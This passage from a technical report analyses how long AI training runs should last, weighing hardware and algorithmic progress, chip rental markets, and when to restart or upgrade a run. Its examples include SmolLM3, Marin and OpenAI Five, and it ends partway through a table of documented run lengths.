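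A simple model, which is this report's own, shows how much this matters. Suppose that each chip does less useful work as the cluster grows, and that in a cluster of M chips it does only half as much as in a very small one. More precisely, a cluster of n chips makes as much progress as n / (1 + n/M) perfectly used ones. The developer can afford a certain number of chip-hours, which would last for a time D on M chips. The effective compute of a run of length L is then proportional to:

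L / (L + D) × e^(−gL)

The first factor rises with L because a longer run uses fewer chips and wastes less of their work. The second falls because the run has to start earlier. The product is greatest when L × (L + D) = D/g. With the 2022 rates for hardware and algorithms, 1/g is 14.6 months, and the optimal lengths are:

| How long the budget lasts on M chips | Optimal run |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.2 months |
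| 1 month | 3.4 months |
| 3 months | 5.3 months |
| 1 year | 8.5 months |
| 5 years | 12.1 months |

A developer with a small budget should rent many chips for a short time, as the objection implies. As the budget grows, the optimal run length approaches 1/g, because adding chips to a cluster that is already far too large does almost nothing. This supports Sevilla and colleagues' decision to restrict their conclusion to the largest runs. However, even a run that would need a year on M chips should be much shorter than 14.6 months.

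The supply of chips is a second obstacle. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that in early 2026, chips for short-notice rental were sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. A lab that waited until just before its deadline to rent chips might have found none.

Large AI labs avoid this risk by signing long contracts. SemiAnalysis reports that they dominate the market for contracts of four to five years, which typically cover clusters of tens of thousands of chips. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but long contracts prevent those labs from returning the chips after a month. A lab with a five-year contract pays for its chips whether or not it is training on them, so it is in much the same position as an owner when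 choosing a run length.

Some contracts are more flexible. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, but from early 2027 the contract or its renewal can be cancelled with 90 days' notice. Even then, Anthropic could plan around a change in its capacity only a few months ahead.

Finally, rents do not always fall. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Over those five months, methods improving at the 2022 rate would have become only 25 percent more efficient, so a developer who waited would have got about 9 percent less effective compute for its money. If methods were improving 3x a year, it would have got about 14 percent more. Prices can also drop suddenly. In November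 2026, SpaceX cut its short-term rent for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, IT之家 reports. A renter should therefore use the expected change in rental prices for the hardware part of g, rather than the long-run trend in chip purchase prices.

### Which scenario fits which lab

Which kinds of progress to count depends on whether starting the run later would change the number and quality of the lab's chips. The lengths below use the 2022 rates and assume a single run with a deadline. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten all of them.

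| Lab | What to count | Optimal run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cluster | Algorithms only: 1/g_S | 22 months |
| Growing fleet, new chips can join the run | Algorithms and fleet growth: ln(1 + g_F/g_S)/g_F | 11.3 months |
| Growing fleet, new chips have to wait for the next run | Hardware, algorithms and budgets: 1/(g_H + g_I + g_S) | 6.5 months |
| Renting at short notice | Algorithms and rental prices, with a limit on useful chips | From about a month to just over a year |

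Epoch's scenarios all include better hardware, so none of them matches the row for a fixed cluster. That row applies to a university with its own machine, or a lab with one long contract and no money for another. If such a lab trains one model after another, the optimal run length falls by a third, to about 15 months.

A lab with a growing fleet will usually fall between the two middle rows, because some of its new chips can join a run and others can't. If the lab saves up for a particular run instead of buying chips continuously, Epoch's figure of 10.2 months fits better than 11.3.

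A lab that rents chips should first check its contract. If the contract commits it to paying for the same chips for years, it should use the row for a fixed cluster, or one of the rows for a growing fleet if it keeps signing new contracts. Only a lab that can choose how many chips to rent, and for how long, has a reason to wait and then train quickly.

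## Estimating how fast hardware and algorithms improve

Epoch AI got its 2025 figure of 8.6 months for the optimal run length by assuming that hardware improves 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, Epoch put the optimum between 6.1 and 14.2 months.

Most of this uncertainty is about algorithms. Epoch's range for hardware is 1.25x to 1.47x a year. With algorithms at 3x, going from the bottom of that range to the top shortens the optimal run only from 9.1 months to 8.1. The range for algorithms is 2x to 6x, which shortens the run from 12.1 months to 5.7, and several published estimates are higher still. (Apart from Epoch's 8.6 months and its interval, the run lengths in this section are this report's own. They use 1.35x for hardware unless stated otherwise.)

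### Computing power per dollar

Epoch AI's 1.35x comes from comparing the speed and price of chips released in different years. The data are in its *Machine learning hardware*, which covers more than 180 AI chips and takes their speeds from manufacturers' datasheets.

A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, gives more weight to the chips that buyers spent the most on. It divides the total speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by their total price. By this measure, performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave this figure in November 2026. Nvidia's chips improved at about the same rate over a longer period. The GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an increase of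 about 49 percent a year.

At 1.49x, the optimal run is 8.0 months instead of 8.6, so it matters little which of the two figures a developer uses.

The timing of a purchase can matter more. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The optimal run would last 10.4 months at the slow rate and 6.7 months at the fast rate. A developer who expects a new generation of chips within months should therefore use a higher rate than the long-run average, and a developer who can already buy the newest generation should use a lower rate.

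Epoch's newer measure doesn't count the speed gained by using shorter numbers. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Developers have been moving to shorter numbers to make training faster, and if they continue, a dollar will buy more training than the 49 percent implies. But the measure also uses peak speeds, so developers gain less than it suggests if they find it harder to keep newer chips busy.

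### Algorithmic progress in image models

The 2022 rate for algorithms came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured how much computation it took to train successive image-recognition networks to match the accuracy of AlexNet. AlexNet, a network from 2012, could name the object in a photograph within five guesses 79.1 percent of the time. By 2019, the best network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs and half as many operations per pass, which reduced the total computation 44-fold.

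The result depends on the target accuracy. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a gain of 30x instead of 44x. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* also criticises the method for being sensitive to the choice of test and threshold.

The difference between 30x and 44x over seven years matters little for planning a run. The annual rates are 1.63x and 1.72x, which give optimal runs of 15.3 and 14.3 months. Language models have improved faster than either rate, which is a bigger problem.

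### Algorithmic progress in language models

Retraining a decade of language models would be expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers had tested them on the same few collections of text. They then fitted a formula for a model's error in predicting that text. In simplified notation, it is:

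error = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the year. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the error falls as models and datasets grow. The rates a and b describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective per year. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth rate of algorithms is a + b.

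According to the fit, the computation needed for a given error halves about every eight months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, which later work usually rounds to 3x. The 90 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to gains of 64x to 1.5x a year. The optimal run would last 2.7 months at the fastest rate and 17.7 months at the slowest, although Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very fast rates.

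*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers newer models and measures what they can do instead of how well they predict text. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model, C, and assumes that:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k separately from improvements in methods, the paper compares models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its LLaMA family. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Raising capability by the same amount each year through compute alone would require ln(F) to increase by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, a year. This is a continuous growth rate, so it can be used directly in the run-length formula. It corresponds to growth of about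 6x a year and an optimal run of just under six months.

This estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The first two generations of LLaMA give 5x and 4x a year, and the third gives 20x. The paper gives no good explanation for the difference and treats the 20x figure as more suspect.

### Why the estimates could be far off

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates of algorithmic progress and found error bars running from about 1.1x to 300x a year. The data are thin because labs often keep their training compute secret and models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. Small samples can also give ridiculous results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total would be 5¹²,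 or more than 200 million.

Estimates from large samples have a different weakness, which Parker Whitfill described in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted assumes that all models from the same date use equally good methods, but some labs are ahead of others. If the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, some of the benefit of their methods is counted as a benefit of computation, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The estimate is too high if the best methods belong to labs with little computation.

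In a simulation in Whitfill's *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, this error reached a factor of four in either direction. The paper also reports weak evidence that the estimate for language models is nine times too high. Dividing the exponential growth rate for 3x a year by nine would give an improvement of only 13 percent a year and an optimal run of 28 months.

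Progress that slow is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons between models. Epoch's review notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The review uses the way MMLU scores rise with compute to estimate a gain of 2x to 5x a year. At those two rates, the optimal run lasts 12.1 and 6.3 months respectively. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2x to 6x.

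Estimates from inside AI companies may count some progress twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, discusses a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 percent of their peak speed. It buys more chips, and utilisation drops to 40 percent because the chips have trouble exchanging data. Its engineers then restore it to 60 percent. The company might call this a 1.5x gain in efficiency, but multiplying the number of chips by a constant 60 percent already includes that gain. Counting it again in g would make waiting look more worthwhile than it is.

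### Methods that work better at larger scale

Algorithmic progress is also hard to estimate because some methods save more computation in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the language-model estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than 2x, and all of them together, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it by 7.9x.

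Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the size of notable models in 2023 gives 352x. Another 3.7x comes from a correction in 2022, when developers learned that they had been making large models too big for the amount of data they used. The remaining methods contribute 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The switch to transformers and the 2022 correction, which both depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms.

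The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. But if it is even roughly right, much of the measured progress is irrelevant to a developer deciding when to start a run. A lab choosing between a run this year and one of the same size next year would use a transformer in both cases. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM may be enormous at that size, but the lab would get no more of it by waiting.

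Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the measured rate of improvement depends entirely on the baseline. It involves a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, with no new inventions along the way. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. For the wait calculation, the right baseline is the best methods available today, at the size of the run the developer is planning.

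Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how much the estimated rate of algorithmic progress can depend on the size of training runs. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, the research organisation calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 if training runs grew as they did in reality. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months. The optimal run lasts 8.1 months at the first rate and 12.8 months at the second. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the one-off switch to the transformer.

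Large labs could still gain a lot from new methods. Forethought cites two studies in which mixture of experts saved far more than 2x in compute. One estimated 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰. A new method of this kind would give the developer of a very large run a strong reason to wait, even if it seemed unremarkable in a small experiment.

AI companies can avoid most of the problem by comparing each model with the one before. Davidson argues that they probably do this every few months, which leaves little time for training runs to grow between measurements. The bias is therefore much smaller than in a comparison going back to 2012. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a developer deciding in 2025 whether to delay a run should use the 2.5x gain measured at the 2025 scale, not the 3.3x measured at the 2026 scale. That gives an optimal run of 9.9 months instead of 8.0.

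Davidson suspects that the rumoured gains of 10x a year come from the calculation that gives the higher figure, and wants companies to publish the data needed to calculate the lower one. Until they do, outsiders can only guess how much to discount such claims.

### Better data and better models

Since 2019, better training data seem to have contributed more than better model designs, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to a 12.0x increase in compute, compared with 3.7x for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

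The two gains were mostly independent of each other, so multiplying them gives a reasonable total of 44x in six years. That is 1.9x a year, which implies an optimal run of 12.9 months. The rate is lower than the 3x a year for earlier language models, partly because the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, already used a transformer, and the switch from the LSTM to the transformer was the largest single gain in the earlier period.

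Comparing costs gives almost the same run length. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The saving reflects cheaper hardware as well as better methods and data. Costs fell about 2.5x a year, so 1/g is 13 months. The post's guess is that better data contributed 8x of the saving and better learning algorithms 5x, roughly in line with the experiment.

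Both comparisons involve models far smaller than those at the frontier. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which can learn from poor text as well as good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on it many times, which works worse than training on more text of lower average quality. They think better model designs have been valuable mainly for making very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. Measuring the computation saved in small runs doesn't capture this benefit. The experiment also uses only public data, while leading labs spend billions of dollars on their own data.

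How a gain affects the optimal run length depends on whether a developer has to start a new run to get it, not on whether it comes from data or from model design.

### Gains that need a new run

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve an existing model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, writing better prompts, and having it generate several answers and choose the best. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 5, and some by a factor of more than 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run.

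Gains this large would shorten the optimal run drastically if they belonged in g, but they do not. Suppose pretraining starts at S and ends at T, and the developer then applies the best post-training methods available at T. Let A(S) be the efficiency of the pretraining methods and P(T) the improvement from post-training. With H(S) for price-performance, as before:

effective compute per dollar = H(S) × A(S) × (T − S) × P(T)

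P(T) depends only on the end date. It multiplies the result by the same amount whether pretraining started early or late, so it has no effect on the best start date. The optimal length depends only on the growth rates of H and A. (This derivation is this report's own.)

It assumes that a new post-training method helps old and new base models equally. This may not be true of reinforcement learning, which Forethought suspects works better on larger models that have had more training. A method that only works on base models with a new design does give the developer a reason to wait. Post-training can also be a long run itself, and the rate of progress in post-training methods then limits its length.

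The best guess in Epoch's review is 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x, but this includes post-training. The review also mentions an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training alone improves 3x a year. If both figures were right, pretraining methods would be improving 3.3x a year, and the optimal pretraining run would be 8.0 months instead of 4.6. The 6x in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also includes some post-training, so it is probably too high for pretraining alone. The 3x from Ho and colleagues covers only pretraining.

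### Catching up with the frontier

The computation needed to match an existing model falls faster than the computation needed to build a better one. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a 2025 post by Scher, estimated how quickly the least computation needed to reach a given test score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction across scores was 16x a year, and a weighted average was 57x. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

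Results for individual scores ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two models that had used a lot of computation for what they could do were inflating the average. When Scher left them out, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The exact rate is therefore doubtful, but the commenter agreed that 3x is too low for catching up.

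Catching up is faster partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch's review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took only 3 percent as much computation to train. A lab trying to build the world's strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so it should not include these gains in g. A lab that is behind can include them, and at 16x a year its optimal run would be 3.9 months.

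The price of using AI is also falling quickly, but for partly different reasons. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running a model that reaches a given test score falls by 5x to 10x a year. This decline reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, as well as more efficient models. The figure does not belong in the calculation because it measures the cost of running models after training. Adding a separate rate for hardware to it would also count better chips twice.

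### The optimal run at different rates of progress

The table below gives 1/g for different rates of algorithmic progress, first with hardware improving 1.35x a year and then with the newer figure of 1.49x. The last column is for a developer who plans an 8.6-month run when algorithms turn out to improve at the rate in that row and hardware at 1.35x a year. It gives the run's effective compute as a share of the most the developer could have had by the same date.

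| Algorithmic progress per year | Optimal run, hardware 1.35x | Optimal run, hardware 1.49x | Result of an 8.6-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12.1 months | 11.0 months | 95% |
| 3x | 8.6 months | 8.0 months | 100% |
| 4x | 7.1 months | 6.7 months | 98% |
| 6x | 5.7 months | 5.5 months | 91% |
| 10x | 4.6 months | 4.4 months | 79% |

At 4x, for example, g is 1.386 + 0.300 = 1.686, and 1/g is 0.593 years, or 7.1 months.

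As the rate of progress rises, each increase shortens the optimal run by less, because the formula uses the logarithm of the rate. Going from 2x to 3x shortens the run by three and a half months, while going from 6x to 10x shortens it by a little more than one month.

For frontier pretraining, the evidence up to 2025 best fits the rows from 2x to 4x. Most of the higher estimates include post-training or measure the cost of catching up, and those that go back to the LSTM include gains that every developer now has. In the 2x to 4x rows, a developer who plans for 8.6 months loses at most 5 percent of the possible effective compute. The rows further down become more relevant if pretraining methods are now improving faster than they did up to 2025, as OpenAI's 2026 results suggest.

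## Deciding whether to continue, upgrade or restart a run already under way

Suppose a developer is two months into a six-month run when a much better training method appears. The run-length calculation assumes smooth, foreseeable progress and a fixed recipe, so it does not cover this case. The developer can carry on with the old recipe, adopt the new method partway and keep the progress made so far, or start again from scratch. (The rules and worked figures in this section are this report's own, except where the text names a source.)

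### When to start again

Let L be the planned length of the run and R the time remaining. Suppose a month of training with the new method is worth m months with the old one. A developer who carries on will end up with L months' worth of work. One who starts again and keeps the same end date has only R months, but each counts m times. Restarting is therefore better if:

mR > L

The break-even value of m is L/R, which rises as the run goes on. For a six-month run:

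| Months completed | Months left | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |

The same rule applies to a developer who wants to reach the planned level of capability as soon as possible. Restarting would take L/m months and continuing would take R months, so restarting is faster when L/m is less than R.

The factor m includes every improvement since the run began, not just the latest one. If efficiency improves 3x a year, four months of ordinary progress makes methods 1.44 times as efficient. A new method that improves efficiency another 2.1x is then enough to bring m to the break-even value of 3.

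A restart is a later run on the same budget, so smooth progress alone never justifies one if the planned run is shorter than the overtaking limit, 1/g. A developer whose run is below that limit needs to reconsider only if progress speeds up or jumps.

The AI company Hugging Face faced this decision in 2025 while training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on a planned 11 trillion tokens. After about 1 trillion tokens, the model was scoring lower on tests than a 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) traces the problem to a bug. The engineers had split the model between pairs of chips and used the same random seed for both parts, so the parts' starting values were related when they should have been independent.

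Hugging Face restarted its run because it expected that continuing would produce a model about as good as the predecessor for almost twice the cost. If "almost twice" is a fair measure of the fix's value, the decision was easy, because the break-even factor after 1 of 11 trillion tokens is only 1.1. The decision would have been close after about 5 trillion tokens, when the factor reaches 1.8.

### Upgrading partway through

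A developer can change a run partway by loading a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's complete state, into a different setup. According to *MoFa* (2025), a checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts them) and the seeds of the random number generators. Training software saves checkpoints regularly, mainly so that a run can recover from failures. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours.

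Suppose an upgrade makes each remaining month worth u months with the old recipe. The run then ends with:

(L − R) + uR

Apart from the cost of switching, this is better than carrying on whenever u is greater than 1. Starting again is better still only if:

m > u + (L − R)/R

If an upgrade two months into a six-month run would improve the remaining months by 1.3x, a restart is justified only if the new method would improve a fresh run by more than 1.8x. Four months in, that threshold rises to 3.3x. If a method works as well in a half-finished run as in a new one, restarting is never worthwhile.

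Data is probably the easiest part of the recipe to change. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained a 375-billion-parameter model on 7.05 trillion tokens, then switched to a mix with more web text for another 8.05 trillion. The team kept the model's parameters but discarded the optimiser's state, then used 1,000 of the remaining 240,000 steps to bring the size of the parameter updates back up to normal. If the new mix improved the rest of the run by 1.3x, restarting with the remaining 8.05 trillion tokens would have made sense only if the mix improved a fresh run by more than 2.2x.

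Marin, an open-source project that began at Stanford, changed the design of a 32-billion-parameter model during a training run in 2025. According to Marin's retrospective, the model's error kept jumping upwards, and after 80,000 steps the team could not stop the jumps by changing the optimiser. The team added QK-Norm, a component that stabilises the part of the network that relates tokens to each other, and loaded the old parameters into the new design. The error rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the jumps stopped. A restart would have meant repeating the 2.7 trillion tokens of training already done, out of an eventual 6.4 trillion, so the switch used far less compute.

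*Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that the same run also moved to an older generation of Google's chips when the newer ones became scarce, and that the team needed only a slight adjustment to fit the model into memory. Moving to newer chips should be possible too, although a recipe designed for older chips may not make full use of the newer ones.

A developer can also go back partway instead of to the beginning. After the first attempt at Marin's final training stage, which used 1.07 trillion tokens, the team found that test questions had leaked into the data and the data was poorly shuffled. It returned to the checkpoint from before that stage and repeated the stage, which meant redoing a sixth of the run. The K2 Team went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, mostly after sudden jumps in error. The furthest it went back was 4,217 steps, less than 1 percent of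 the run.

Improvements that a developer can adopt partway give less reason to delay a run. Let g_u be the growth rate of methods that can join a run already under way, and g_f that of methods that need a new run. The calculation is the same as for a growing fleet of chips, and the optimal length is:

L = ln(1 + g_u/g_f) / g_u

If methods improve 3x a year and half of that growth rate comes from improvements that can be added mid-run, the optimal run length on a fixed cluster rises from 10.9 months to 15.1. If every improvement could be added, the optimal length would have no limit. Patel and Han's finding that better data has contributed more than better model design since 2019 suggests that the share that can be added mid-run could be large. However, the formula assumes that training done with the old recipe keeps its full value after the switch.

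### OpenAI Five and Rerun

In 2019, OpenAI compared a repeatedly upgraded run with a fresh one. Its system, OpenAI Five, learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes a single run that lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The system beat the world champions shortly before the run ended. During the run, the engineers made more than twenty major changes, using a technique they called surgery. They changed the network, added features of the game they had initially left out, and adapted the system to new versions of Dota 2.

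Surgery produces a new network that starts out playing as well as the old one. To enlarge a layer, the engineers gave the new units random incoming connections but set their outgoing connections to zero, so the new units had no effect on play until training changed those connections. In another case OpenAI describes, one part of the network chose both where a character would move and where it would place a ward, an item that reveals part of the map. The system often dropped wards in the direction it was walking, so the engineers split that part into two identical copies that training could then adjust separately.

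After the championship match, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final recipe.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 months, including 180 days of training | 2 months |
| Compute | 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days | 150 ± 5 petaFLOP/s-days |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so Rerun took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth as much as OpenAI Five. These figures cover only the chips that adjusted the network, which accounted for about 30 percent of the cost. OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill level than Rerun reached, so more training might not have brought it up to Rerun's level.

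The comparison makes Rerun look better than it should, because Rerun started with a recipe that had taken ten months of experiments to develop. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of the twenty major changes would have stretched the project to 40 months, although they would probably have made fewer changes. Surgery also allowed OpenAI to adopt a new version of the game eight days before the championship match, when it was far too late to restart training.

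A restart in January 2019 might have worked, though. OpenAI made a major change on 23 January, 80 days before the match, and didn't make another until 5 April. Rerun later took only 55 days. A run restarted in January would have lacked some later tuning and might have taken longer, but the engineers could still have used surgery to apply the April update.

### How well old progress carries over

Experiments with small language models suggest why an upgraded run can end up behind a fresh one. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained models on D₁ tokens of general text. They then either trained them further on code or mathematics, or enlarged them and continued with general text. The second stage used D₂ tokens. Across more than 450 runs, the final error followed this formula, in which the other letters are positive constants:

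error = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

A longer first stage reduces the error at the start of the second, through the factor D₁^(−α₁). But it also weakens the exponent on D₂, so the model then improves more slowly. If the second stage is long enough, a model trained from scratch can do better. For a developer considering an upgrade, u may therefore fall as the run goes on, which partly offsets the rising break-even factor for a restart.

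*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) found a similar limit on converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. Conversion beat training from scratch only if the model was small or the original training had been short.

*μpscaling small models* (2026) found that reusing a smaller trained model saved computation in every case it tested. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small version of GPT-2, widened it and continued training until it matched a wide model trained from scratch. This took less than half as much computation, including the small model's training. For an image-recognition network, the saving was only a quarter.

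The results differ partly because the studies made different changes and continued training for different lengths of time. The studies also used much smaller runs than those at the frontier. Marin and the K2 Team showed that large runs can continue successfully after a change of design or data, but neither had an equivalent of Rerun, so it is hard to know how much better a fresh model would have been. A developer should therefore treat the 15.1 months above as optimistic.

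### Progress in random jumps

Sevilla and colleagues argue that uncertainty should make runs shorter. Whether it should depends on how the developer values a better model, as the earlier example with an unknown rate of progress showed. The same is true when the average rate is known but improvements arrive at random times.

Suppose methods stay the same until a breakthrough makes them 1.73 times as efficient, and such breakthroughs happen twice a year on average. Two breakthroughs together make methods about 3 times as efficient. A developer has to fix the start date in advance.

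If the developer counts every doubling equally, the optimal run length depends on the average logarithm of efficiency. Each breakthrough adds ln 1.73, or 0.55, so the growth rate is 1.10 a year. The optimal run lasts 10.9 months, the same as with smooth progress of 3x a year.

If the developer wants the highest expected effective compute, the best run length depends on how fast average efficiency grows. Each breakthrough adds 73 percent, so average efficiency grows at a rate of 2 × 0.73, or 1.46 a year, and the optimal run lasts 8.2 months. The average grows faster because of occasional very good years. About one year in seven has four or more breakthroughs, which make methods at least nine times as efficient. Uncertainty about timing therefore shortens the run only for a developer willing to bet on such years.

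A separate argument for not being committed applies whichever goal developers have. Suppose a lab has a cluster and a deadline in 12 months. A method that gets four times as much training done per month is equally likely to appear in month 6 or not at all. The table gives the work done by the deadline, in months of training with today's methods.

| Plan | No new method | New method | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
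| Start now and never restart | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Commit to starting in month 6 | 6 | 24 | 15 |
| Start now and restart if the method appears | 12 | 24 | 18 |

The flexible plan matches or beats the other two in both cases, so it is the best choice for either goal. The run still lasts the full 12 months if no new method appears, so the plan does not involve scheduling a shorter run. A lab whose cluster would otherwise be idle loses little by starting early, as long as it can restart.

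Planning short runs helps when a lab cannot abandon a run, for instance because it has promised customers a model by a certain date. Such a lab can change its plans only between runs, and short runs give it more chances to do so.

Sevilla and colleagues also point out that bugs can force developers to discard half-finished runs. Suppose this happens at a constant rate h, and a discarded run leaves the developer with nothing by the deadline. The chance that a run of length L survives is e^(−hL), so the run length that maximizes expected effective compute falls from 1/g to 1/(g + h). With a 20 percent risk per year, h is 0.22, and with growth of 3x a year the optimal run shortens from 10.9 months to 9.1. The real effect should be smaller, because developers can often return to a checkpoint or, like Hugging Face, catch the problem early and start again.

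### Waiting for new chips

New generations of chips are jumps that developers can usually see coming. Suppose the deadline is T months away and chips with k times the price-performance will arrive in d months. A developer who waits for them does k(T − d) months' worth of work instead of T, so waiting is better if:

k(T − d) > T

This is the restart rule with k in place of m. If price-performance improves 1.35x a year but all the progress comes in a new generation every two years, each generation has 1.82 times the price-performance of the last. With 12 months to the deadline, the developer should wait for new chips if they will arrive within 5.4 months.

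This leaves out improvements in methods, which continue between chip releases. If methods improve 3x a year, the best run on any one generation of chips lasts 10.9 months, compared with 8.6 months when hardware also improves smoothly. The best plan then depends on when the next generation arrives:

| New chips arrive | Best plan |
|---|---|
| More than 10.9 months before the deadline | Train on the new chips for 10.9 months |
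| Between 2.9 and 10.9 months before | Start as soon as the new chips arrive |
| Less than 2.9 months before | Train on the old chips for 10.9 months |

If the new chips arrive five months before the deadline, for example, the developer should train for five months. That gives 47 percent more effective compute than an 8.6-month run on the old chips.

The decision depends on when the developer can start using the chips, which may be well after their release. If late delivery leaves the developer only two and a half months instead of five, the run will achieve about 10 percent less than a 10.9-month run on the old chips would have. In this example, the developer gains much more by waiting if the chips arrive on time than it loses if they are two and a half months late.

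## Checking the calculation against real training runs

Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months, which counts progress in hardware and algorithms, comes to 262 days. Epoch AI also keeps a list of how long developers spent training notable models since 2010. Only five runs on the list lasted more than half as long as the limit, and only two exceeded it. (Comparisons with the limit are this report's own, as are other calculations in this section for which the text names no source.)

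### Documented run lengths

The first six lengths in the table below come from Epoch's list, and some are estimates. The other four cover pretraining only and come from the developers' accounts in *Olmo 3* (2025), Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, *EngGPT2* (2026) and *SHARE* (2026).

| Model | Published | Length in days | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 95 | 36% |
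| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 180 | 69% |
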